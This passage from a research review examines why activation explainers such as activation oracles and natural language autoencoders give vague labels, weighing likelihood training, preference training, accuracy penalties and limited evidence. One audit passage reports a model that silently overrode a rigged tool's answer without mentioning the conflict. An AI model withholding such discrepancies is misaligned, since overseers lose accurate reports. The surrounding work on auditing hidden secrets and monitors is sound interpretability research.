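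The small gain from MMI may also reflect a shortage of good candidates. *Teaching Machines to Converse* notes that the candidates from beam search often differ only in punctuation or word endings, so reranking them can change little. It proposes a search that penalises lower-ranked continuations of the same partial reply, so that the candidates include replies with different beginnings. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, built mutual information into the training itself. They also distinguished variety from information, since "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" differ in wording but are equally uninformative.

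In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) reviewed several of these diagnoses and added their own, overconfidence. In the examples they plotted, the model's confidence in each next word rose as the reply went on, and they suspected that the message's influence faded at the same time. They thought each diagnosis probably explained part of the problem, which seems fair given how much the remedies differ.

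### How much carries over to explainers

Today's explainers usually produce text by sampling, which means drawing each word at random according to its probability, so a central step of the argument doesn't apply to them. In the example about ages, a system that sampled would give an age 96% of the time. Serban and colleagues found that most of a real model's replies were generic under beam search, but that replies sampled from the same model contained many words specific to the topic. Training by likelihood therefore doesn't have to lead to generic text. Li and colleagues knew that sampling would add variety, but they preferred to correct the objective rather than add noise to a bad one.

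Sampling is often less random than this. A setting called temperature makes probable words more probable when it is below 1, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable next word. If temperature applied to whole replies in the example about ages, the share of "I don't know" would rise from 4% at a temperature of 1 to 12% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.25. Some studies of explainers don't sample at all for part of their work. For example, Torrielli and colleagues had activation oracles always pick the most probable next word in two of the five methods they compared.

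Voting among samples could also bring back generic text. On the task of naming a secret word, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each item and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, although only 19.4% of the items passed. This works well for a single word, but samples of longer descriptions would probably agree on the general theme more often than on any detail, so the vote would favour the generic part.

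The models also differ in their later training. The dialogue models learned their stock phrases from film subtitles and Twitter, but the chat models that label features have also had preference training, which changes what they are likely to write. The likelihood argument fits activation oracles better. An oracle starts as such a chat model, but the last stage of its training teaches it to reproduce fixed answers about activations, much as the dialogue models learned to reproduce replies.

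The argument holds up best when the input doesn't determine the answer. Bauer and colleagues suspect this happened in the original oracle's training. One of its datasets, LatentQA, contains specific questions about complicated prompts, and they think the answers are often hard to recover from the activations. They replaced it with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the activations could plausibly contain the answer but the preceding text would not give it away. This one change raised the oracle's overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, and its answers became more specific.

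The result resembles Wei and colleagues' shuffled translations, but it is not a clean test because the new dataset also used the subject model's own reasoning and a newer model wrote the questions. Likelihood training on unanswerable questions also need not teach vagueness. If a model learned the spread of possible answers perfectly, sampling from it would give specific answers that were usually wrong. Bauer and colleagues mention guessing as a likely effect of the old dataset. The same flaw in the data could therefore lead to vague answers with greedy search and invented details with sampling.

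The closest to a direct test on explainers comes from Torrielli and colleagues, who found that oracles were more accurate when they chose the secret word from a list. They attribute the gain to surface form competition from generic words, but a list also rules out other kinds of failure. For one of the four oracles, 14% of the answers given without a list were empty and counted as wrong, and an oracle choosing from a list can't give an empty answer. The gain therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost without a list was due to generic words.

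A better test would use cases where a current explainer gives a generic explanation and researchers already know a correct, specific one. They could then measure the probability of both explanations with and without the activation. If the likelihood account is right, the specific explanation should have lower probability but higher PMI, and it should appear more often with sampling than with greedy search. None of the studies above ran this test, so applying the account to explainers is still an inference from dialogue systems.

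## The view that training for approval and accuracy teaches vagueness

Developers train the chat models that label features in two stages, first to predict text and then on judgments of their answers. The second account of generic explanations attributes them to the later stage, because judges may penalise wrong details more than missing ones. But some judges reward answers that people like and others reward true answers, and these rewards seem to affect a model's wording differently.

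The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should therefore prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

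Preference training could affect explanations in three ways. It could add hedging words, so that an explainer writes "probably the month of May". It could reduce variety, so that an explainer gives the same answer each time someone asks about a feature. Or it could make the content less specific, so that an explainer writes "temporal language" instead of "the month of May". These effects can occur separately. An explainer that always answers "the month of May" has no variety but is specific.

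### Hedging and confidence

The claim that RLHF makes models hedge is too strong, and most of the evidence on wording points the other way. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) tested nine chat models on multiple-choice questions, with prompts that mostly asked them to express how sure they were. On average, 20% of the answers expressed certainty and 14% contained a hedge. Only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged answers, so the hedges did carry some information.

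Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find out where this habit came from. The base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and so did a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on example answers but not with RLHF. The RLHF versions expressed certainty more often than they hedged.

They then tested an open reward model on stock phrases that begin an answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty scored 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged answers would mean people prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. Yet in the datasets behind the reward model, people chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model seems to have greatly amplified people's mild dislike of hedging, although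 short stock phrases are an unusual input for it.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias in numerical confidence. They asked two models, each with and without preference training, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. The preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top, while the versions without it used more of the scale. The researchers also added random confidence scores to answers that people had already compared. When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if people had rejected that answer.

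Preference training doesn't have to produce this bias. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on answers people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy shrank by 6.44 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers may have changed their training since.

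If these results carry over to explainers, RLHF would make them give explanations like "temporal language" without a hedge such as "probably", and readers might take them as certain. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the 25 participants relied on answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

### Less variety between answers

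There is better evidence that preference training reduces variety, which researchers call mode collapse. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) listed a narrow range of outputs as a known characteristic of RLHF models, and Kirk and colleagues reported a loss of diversity the same year. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced the loss through the training of Tulu 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint from each stage. Diversity, measured as 100% minus the average similarity between answers to the same prompt, fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Some of this drop came before DPO, from training on example answers.

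Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the people who compare the answers. They suggest that people tend to favour familiar text, and they model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log p_base(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, p_base is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias towards typical text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct and tested whether people rated the more probable answer as more helpful. People did, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

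The bias has a larger effect after training. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Substituting the reward above, without the noise, gives:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Since γ is greater than 1, answers that were already common become more common still. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

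The three made-up labels for the May feature, which had probabilities of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.03, show how this could favour generic text. If people think all three are equally good and γ is 3, the share of "temporal language" among them rises from 57% to 82%, and the share of "the month of May" falls from 9% to 0.3%. A strong enough preference for specific labels could reverse this. For "the month of May" to become the most likely label, its true reward must exceed that of "temporal language" by 5.7β, compared with 1.9β if people had no bias.

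The value of 3 is only an illustration. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimates can't be put directly into the formula. People may also have rated probable answers more helpful because they were clearer or better organised than equally correct but improbable ones, so the ratings don't prove that people like familiar text for its own sake.

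Similarity scores can also exaggerate the loss of variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that when two answers to the same prompt express different ideas, they still score above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Jiang and colleagues' pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but some of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

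Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the comparison in each of 750 metaphors about time, which avoided the need for similarity scores. Of these metaphors, 80.5% compared time to a river. However, neither they nor Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of preference training. Jiang and colleagues write that the causes of the similarity between models are unclear because companies don't disclose how they train their models.

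Other kinds of later training can also reduce variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even choice among several options. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, which the study attributes to instruction tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) agrees that preference training has reduced variety, but finds that models can also be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

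It's unclear how much this matters for generic explanations. These studies measure how much answers to one prompt vary, but explanations are generic when they vary too little from one feature to another. Giving a feature the same specific label every time does no harm. In Jiang and colleagues' data, random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, so the models were clearly responding to what people asked. But those requests had little in common, whereas requests to label features usually share the same instructions and differ only in the sample texts, so a strong habit might affect the answers more.

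### Less specific content

There is less evidence on whether preference training makes content less specific. The most relevant is from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, in which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour vague answers. They had GPT-4o write two answers, one vaguer than the other, to each of 100 questions, most of them about language processing research. In their illustration, the specific answer is that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", and the vague answer is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

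Three people judged each pair. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of these judges on more than half of the pairs on average, so they were no better than a coin toss at predicting which answer people would prefer. They also chose the vague answer much more often than people did. Three commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges had a similar bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people who compare answers for the training data penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. The account depends on this mechanism, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test it. They define a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, so the reward models may instead have favoured vague answers for covering more of the topic. All four reward models also learned from the same collection of comparisons,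 so they aren't independent evidence. When the researchers added examples in which the vague answer lost, the reward models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. This suggests that the bias depends on the data and that developers can reduce it.

Training with reward models that penalise hedges and favour broad claims should produce confident, generic explainers. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, not language models trained with them. None of the researchers discussed here compared a base model with its preference-trained version as explainers of the same features, so the link between RLHF and generic explanations is an inference. Tulu 3's checkpoints share a base model, so researchers could test the link by giving each checkpoint the same texts and comparing how specific their labels are at equal accuracy.

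### Why a penalty for false claims favours general ones

A reward for accuracy can favour generic claims even if the judge doesn't prefer them. Suppose that an explainer can make a specific claim or a generic one. The specific claim has a 40% chance of being right, and it scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The generic claim has a 95% chance of being right, but because it conveys little, it scores only +0.2 if right and still scores −1 if wrong. The expected scores are:

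specific: 0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 1 = −0.20

generic: 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1 = +0.14

The generic claim has the higher expected score, even though a correct specific claim is worth five times as much. A specific claim with probability p of being right does better only when 2p − 1 > 0.14, so the explainer has to be more than 57% sure of it.

More generally, let c be the penalty for a false claim and G the expected score of the generic claim. The specific claim wins when:

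p > (G + c)/(1 + c)

The table shows how the result changes with the scoring. The chances of being right stay at 40% and 95%.

| Credit for a true generic claim | Penalty for a false claim | Expected score, specific | Expected score, generic | Specific claim wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.80 | +0.09 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.14 | 57% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.17 | 44% |
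| 0.2 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.19 | 19% |

If generic claims earn no credit, a specific claim must be more than 47.5% likely to be right to outscore a generic one on average, down from 57%. The specific claim here is only 40% likely to be right, so the generic claim still scores higher. If the explainer can also leave the claim out and score 0, omission scores higher than either. Removing the penalty for wrong claims makes the specific claim score much higher than the generic one, but then the explainer has no reason to avoid inventing details.

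A generic claim can tell the reader more than a specific one. In the earlier example, where 4 of 1,000 features concern May and 60 concern time, "temporal language" conveyed 4.1 bits. "The month of May" with a 40% chance of being right conveys only about 2.2 bits if the other 60% is spread over all the remaining features. But if the feature is certain to concern time and has a 40% chance of concerning May, "temporal language, possibly the month of May" conveys about 4.7 bits, more than either label alone. A judge that marks each claim true or false and ignores "possibly" would discourage this answer, because the claim about May is more likely to be wrong than right.

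If a judge doesn't penalize hedged errors, the explainer can hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions by comparing individual claims. To discourage excessive hedging, it multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge above a limit that grows with the caption's length, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to 61%. It also counts some uses of "or" as hedges, since a caption that calls a car "red or orange" is correct if the car is either color.

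A model can satisfy a reward for accuracy in ways other than being vague. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several methods of training models to make true statements. One reward gave true claims the same credit whether or not they addressed the question, so a model could raise its score with irrelevant facts. Another favoured short answers. An explainer could do the same, for example by adding that a text is in English or by describing only its last word.

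### An explainer trained for accuracy

The closest direct test on explainers comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained these autoencoders (NLAs) on activations from the chat model Qwen3-8B. The standard reward depends only on how closely the NLA can rebuild the activation from its text, so it doesn't measure whether the text is true. A wrong name can even raise the reward if it resembles the right one, because the two names may correspond to similar activations.

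Bazzani and Mossing first tried to reduce false claims by penalising them throughout training. False claims fell, but apparently because the explanations became vaguer and more hedged rather than more informative.

In one example, the source text announces an event for students of Korean and mentions Cornell gift cards. The standard NLA named two wrong universities, describing a "UC Berkeley student organization presentation" and a "Korean language club at Loyola Chicago". The NLA trained with the penalty named no university, not even Cornell. It described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation" in a "likely university setting", which is true but would fit thousands of other announcements. This description also contains hedges of the kind *ClaimDiff-RL* guards against, such as "event or presentation".

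Researchers have found that rewards based on human approval made models sound more certain, but this reward made the NLA sound less certain. The effect therefore depends on what the judge rewards, and "preference training" is too broad a term for the cause.

Bazzani and Mossing then applied the accuracy reward only at the end. They trained three NLAs for 500 iterations with the standard reward and for another 50 with the extra one. For each explanation, Claude Opus 4.8 saw the text up to the activation and four continuations sampled by a model. It scored the accuracy of the explanation from 1 to 9. They added the following term to the standard reward, where s is the score:

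0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

A perfect score added 0.0213, and the lowest score subtracted the same amount. They chose this size so that the term would account for about half of the variation in the total reward. They phased the term in over the first 25 iterations.

The shorter run substantially increased the share of checkable claims that were accurate. Vagueness, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the subject model's activations. Most other tests showed no meaningful loss. This result is much better than the longer run's, though vagueness still rose, as the calculation predicts.

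It's hard to tell why the shorter run did better. One possibility is that the NLA had less time to become vague. It had already learned to write specific text, and the training included a small penalty for moving away from the checkpoint where the run began. The judge's instructions may also have mattered. Under the published instructions for the short run, vague but true statements "earn near-nothing", while claims that are both specific and correct get high credit. Bazzani and Mossing don't say whether the longer run used the same instructions, and they describe that run only as penalising false claims. If its judge gave more credit to vague statements, the instructions may explain much of the difference.

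Better instructions may not be enough. The same instructions say that wrong claims "cost heavily" and that a short explanation without errors should rank above a detailed one with errors. As the table shows, a heavy penalty can favour generic claims even when those claims earn no credit. If an NLA's confidence in a detail is below 50%, leaving it out may still give it the best score.

The experiment supports the account for accuracy rewards but provides little evidence about RLHF. The standard NLA also began as a chat model, and its first training examples were descriptions written by another chat model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It still produced plenty of specific details, many of them false. Any tendency towards vagueness it inherited from earlier training was therefore too weak to survive or to show once its reward depended on rebuilding the activation.

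## The view that a general description is often the accurate one

The expected-score calculation started from only a 40% chance that the specific claim was right. According to the third account of generic explanations, such chances may be low because the texts or activations don't support anything more specific. In that case, an explainer that writes "temporal language" has described its evidence correctly, and training it to be more specific would only make it guess.

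People often give a general answer when they can't support a specific one. A historian who can't determine the exact year of a letter may date it to the 1780s. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described such answers as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, because a wider range is more likely to contain the truth but gives the listener less information. They also found that people who compared estimates often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value to a very wide one that contained it.

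*Hedging Your Bets* (2012), by Deng, Krause and colleagues, applies the same trade-off to image classifiers. It arranges categories in a hierarchy and has the classifier give the most informative answer it can while keeping its overall accuracy above a chosen level. Suppose a classifier must be at least 90% sure of each answer. It would answer "dog" for a blurred photo that is 45% likely to show a Labrador, 35% a golden retriever and 15% some other dog, but "Labrador" for a sharp photo that is 97% likely to show one.

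The classifier gives general answers only when the photo is unclear. If explainers are general for the same reason, their descriptions should become more specific as the evidence improves, and they should give a general description only when the evidence supports nothing more specific.

### Themes and details in NLA explanations

The best support for this view is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' analysis of invented details. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, including the one about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims that could be checked against each document, then judged how specific each claim was and whether the document supported it. Some claims described a theme, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records". Others gave names, such as the historical figure Jungjong, or details, such as supposed quotations.

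The NLA's claims about a document's themes were true more often than its claims about specific details. Most false claims were still related to the document, like the source that the NLA wrongly named for the Korean text. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a document, claims that appeared at several tokens were true more often than claims that appeared at only one.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the second model rebuilt the activation. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those near the topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, so a wrong detail can still carry some information about the activation. These differences held on average but were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

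Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading NLA explanations for their themes, giving a specific claim more weight if it recurs across tokens, and checking claims about the input against the input itself. They followed this advice in their audit of Opus 4.6. The model had used a code tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, tracing how features influence an output, confirmed that the model had computed the answer in advance.

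The advice is sensible, but the analysis supports the view less than it seems to. A general claim is always at least as likely to be true as a specific claim that implies it. For example, a text that mentions a particular Joseon king also mentions the Joseon dynasty. Themes would therefore tend to be more accurate than details whether the details were missing from the activation or the NLA had misread them.

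A cautious classifier that was sure of the dynasty but not of the source would have named only the dynasty, whereas the NLA named a source too. This may be partly because it was initially trained on descriptions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote with the source text in view and with instructions to be "specific and precise". The NLA has to write in the same style from an activation alone.

Later training doesn't seem to correct this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased under the standard training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting what the model would do. So the general part of an NLA explanation is often the accurate part, but NLAs also add specific details.

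The usefulness of an explanation also depends on more than its accuracy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an explanation with false claims can still help a monitor pick the true account of a model's behaviour from among similar false ones, as long as its true claims distinguish the true account from the others. An accurate theme would not help if it fit every account.

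### Information that activations may lack

The NLA analysis covered only claims about the input text. Auditors more often want to know why a model did something, and activations may contain less information about that. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on surprising behaviour found in replies to mostly real user prompts. An AI agent edited each prompt to find out what caused the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the error, so the original names had apparently caused it.

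They then gave another language model, the predictor, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the chance that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. An edit counted as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15. In some runs, the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features up to five times. The table shows the AUC for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

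| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini substantially worse. The result was the same for a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, and when the predictor could use the tools more often.

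The NLA's explanations almost always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. The explanations that the predictor read stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 effective edits (0.6%). Running the NLA on every token of the transcript raised this to only 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

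One failure came from a generic explanation. Asked to write an introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped this, apparently because Gemma had read "gave the crew" as a donation. At the word "Crew", the NLA described only the topic, a 1960s television show. That description was true, but the predictor found no sign in it that the word mattered and lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would have an effect, from 34% to 20%.

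When the NLA changed the predictor's verdict, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones. A general description may be all that an activation supports, but the predictor seems to have treated the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was no cause.

Karvonen and colleagues leave open why the causal link was missing. An activation may record what a model is representing without recording how one part of the prompt led to the behaviour. Researchers would then need to examine the model's weights or trace its computation. Alternatively, the link may be present in a form that current tools don't describe. The effects of some edits may be unpredictable without running them, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

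They also question how much the themes in NLA explanations add. They took the four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. For every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the rigged tool, both models put it first in all ten attempts. An auditor would still need to know which guess was right, but a model could have suggested these themes without an NLA.

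Giving an explainer more evidence helps, as expected if limited evidence causes some of the vagueness. Bauer and colleagues asked the original type of oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens. Supplying five neighbouring layers instead of one was also among the changes that most reduced their oracle's vagueness. Bazzani and Mossing improved NLAs by adding activations from more layers and positions. An explainer can therefore receive too little evidence even when the subject model's activations as a whole contain more.

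### Whether vagueness follows the evidence

If vague answers reflect weak evidence, explainers should be less confident when they are likely to be wrong. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with their secret-word task, which uses 20 words. They compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. In one, the oracle rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

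| Measure of confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Probability when choosing from the 20 words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

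The written number was almost useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. But the other measures show that the oracles did contain information about whether they were right. For example, when they had to choose one of five labels, "very high" was almost always the most likely, but they gave it a higher probability when their answers were right. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the oracles have kept the overconfidence of chat models.

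The same study has a more direct test of vagueness than the written number. In nearly all the wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and instead wrote words such as "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. When it had to choose from the 20 words on these same samples, it picked the right one 32% to 48% of the time, depending on the oracle, compared with 5% for random guessing. Even when none of 20 sampled answers had named the secret word, it chose correctly 23% to 30% of the time.

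This doesn't prove that the oracle should have named the word, because a list is itself evidence. Suppose all the possible words are equally likely beforehand, and an activation then makes the right word 20 times as likely as any other. If there are 20 possible words, the right one has a probability of 20/39, or 51%. If there are 10,000, it has a probability of 20/10,019, or about 0.2%. An oracle could therefore do well with a list and still have good reason not to name a word without one.

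Some of the vague answers may reflect this kind of uncertainty. Wrong answers that copied a word from the question or the prompt usually had a lower probability than right answers, and the oracle's samples agreed on them less often. But weak evidence for "leaf" would justify an answer such as "something to do with plants", whereas "secret" repeats a word from the question and would be equally uninformative for all 20 words.

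Yes-or-no questions show the same gap between what an oracle writes and the information it has. In the sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues, the original oracle tended to answer "No", even though its probabilities gave an AUC of 0.83. An oracle might, for example, give "Yes" a probability of about 30% for sycophantic transcripts and 10% for honest ones. It would answer "No" to all of them, because "Yes" never reaches 50%, but a cut-off at 20% would separate the two groups. If "No" had meant that the activations contained no relevant evidence, the AUC in the test would have been close to 0.5.

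Answering "No" every time can be reasonable if sycophancy is rare. If only 5% of transcripts are sycophantic, evidence that quadruples the odds of sycophancy raises its probability to only about 17%, so "No" is the better guess. But an auditor would want to know that the probability had more than tripled, which a one-word answer doesn't show. The auditor could use the probabilities instead, but would need some transcripts with known answers to choose a cut-off.

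### Concepts that an oracle learns not to report

An oracle can also fail on a particular concept while reading others well. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf".

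The effect was clearest for subject models that gave hints about their word and had extra training only on this game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. The figures were still 99%, 86% and 51% when close answers such as "tree" for "leaf" were counted, so the oracles were not just replacing the exact word with a similar one.

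The missing word seems to have been present in the subject model's activations, since the original oracle could usually find it. It also seems to have been present in the activations of the oracles that failed to name it. When the subject model was giving hints, a simple classifier trained on those oracles' activations identified the hidden word, out of five, about 93% of the time. The classifier may partly have recognized the individual subject models instead of their words, a problem that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for a similar test on the subject models themselves.

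Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers undid the changes that oracle training had made to six of the middle layers only. The right word became 1.5 to 3 times as probable, depending on the word. The oracle received the same activations in both cases, so a lack of evidence can't explain the lower probability under the fully trained oracle.

The failing oracles often showed no sign of low confidence. In one comparison using the "leaf" model, the original oracle gave its top answer a probability of 80% and "leaf" 63%. The oracle trained on "leaf" gave its top answer 86% and "leaf" only 28%. For subject models trained to refuse attempts to extract their word, the new oracles' answers were much less spread out than the original oracle's, even though they were often wrong. An auditor who used low confidence as a warning would therefore miss many of these failures.

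In a model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon", each oracle had trouble mainly with the word from its own training. When the model gave hints, the "leaf" oracle assigned a probability of 1.1% to "leaf" and 23.9% to "moon", compared with 6.0% and 32.0% for the original oracle. This matters for audits because an auditor might naturally train an explainer on the model under investigation. But the experiment used only five words and one small model, and it mostly measured whether the oracle named the word, not how general its other answers were.

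### Which vague answers the view explains

The view is most plausible when the activations lack the details an explainer is asked for. An activation may preserve a document's theme but not an exact name or quotation. A single activation may also lack information about the cause of a behaviour, though the study of edited prompts doesn't settle this. Similarly, some features have no coherent pattern for a label to describe. In all these cases, training an explainer to be more specific would tend to make it invent details.

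The view doesn't explain answers that stay the same when the evidence changes. The oracle that wrote "the number 10" for several different sums and the one that gave the same verdict on complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases were not using a broader category. It also doesn't explain the uninformative written confidence or the concepts that oracles learned not to report, because other measurements recovered information that the text left out. When an oracle writes "secret" for a secret word, the evidence may be too weak to name the word in free text, but it often supports a better answer than "secret".

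An auditor can check a vague answer by giving the explainer more activations or a list of possible answers. If the explainer then does clearly better than it would without the activations, they contained more information than the vague answer conveyed. If it doesn't, the explainer may still have missed information that was there. For example, an auditor who relied only on the oracles trained on "leaf" would greatly underestimate how much the "leaf" model's activations contain about its secret.

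## Whether the scores given to explanations reward broad ones

Researchers usually score feature labels automatically and use the scores to choose between explainers, compare SAEs and sometimes train explainers. If the scores favour broad labels, this selection will produce more of them, whatever made the labels broad in the first place.

### How judges score feature labels

OpenAI introduced the first widely used method, simulation scoring, in 2023. A language model reads a neuron's label and some texts, then predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between its predictions p and the true activations a, where p̄ and ā are their averages:

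r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost at $4,700 per million features with a small commercial model, compared with $125 for two simpler methods of its own. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presented five new ways of scoring labels, all cheaper than simulation.

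The two simpler methods, detection and fuzzing, are now standard. In detection, a language model judge reads the label and a mix of texts that do and don't activate the feature, and decides which ones do. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones the label describes. Random guessing scores 50% on either test if there are equal numbers of right and wrong cases.

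### A broad label can score 99%

Detection can miss that a label is too broad, such as the label "stop" for the feature active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a judge applies this label without error to 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't. If the texts that don't activate it are random, perhaps one of them contains "stop" in some other context. The judge then gets only that text wrong, and the label scores 99%. If all 50 of them contain "stop", the same label scores 50%.

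| Label | Random negatives | Every negative contains "stop" |
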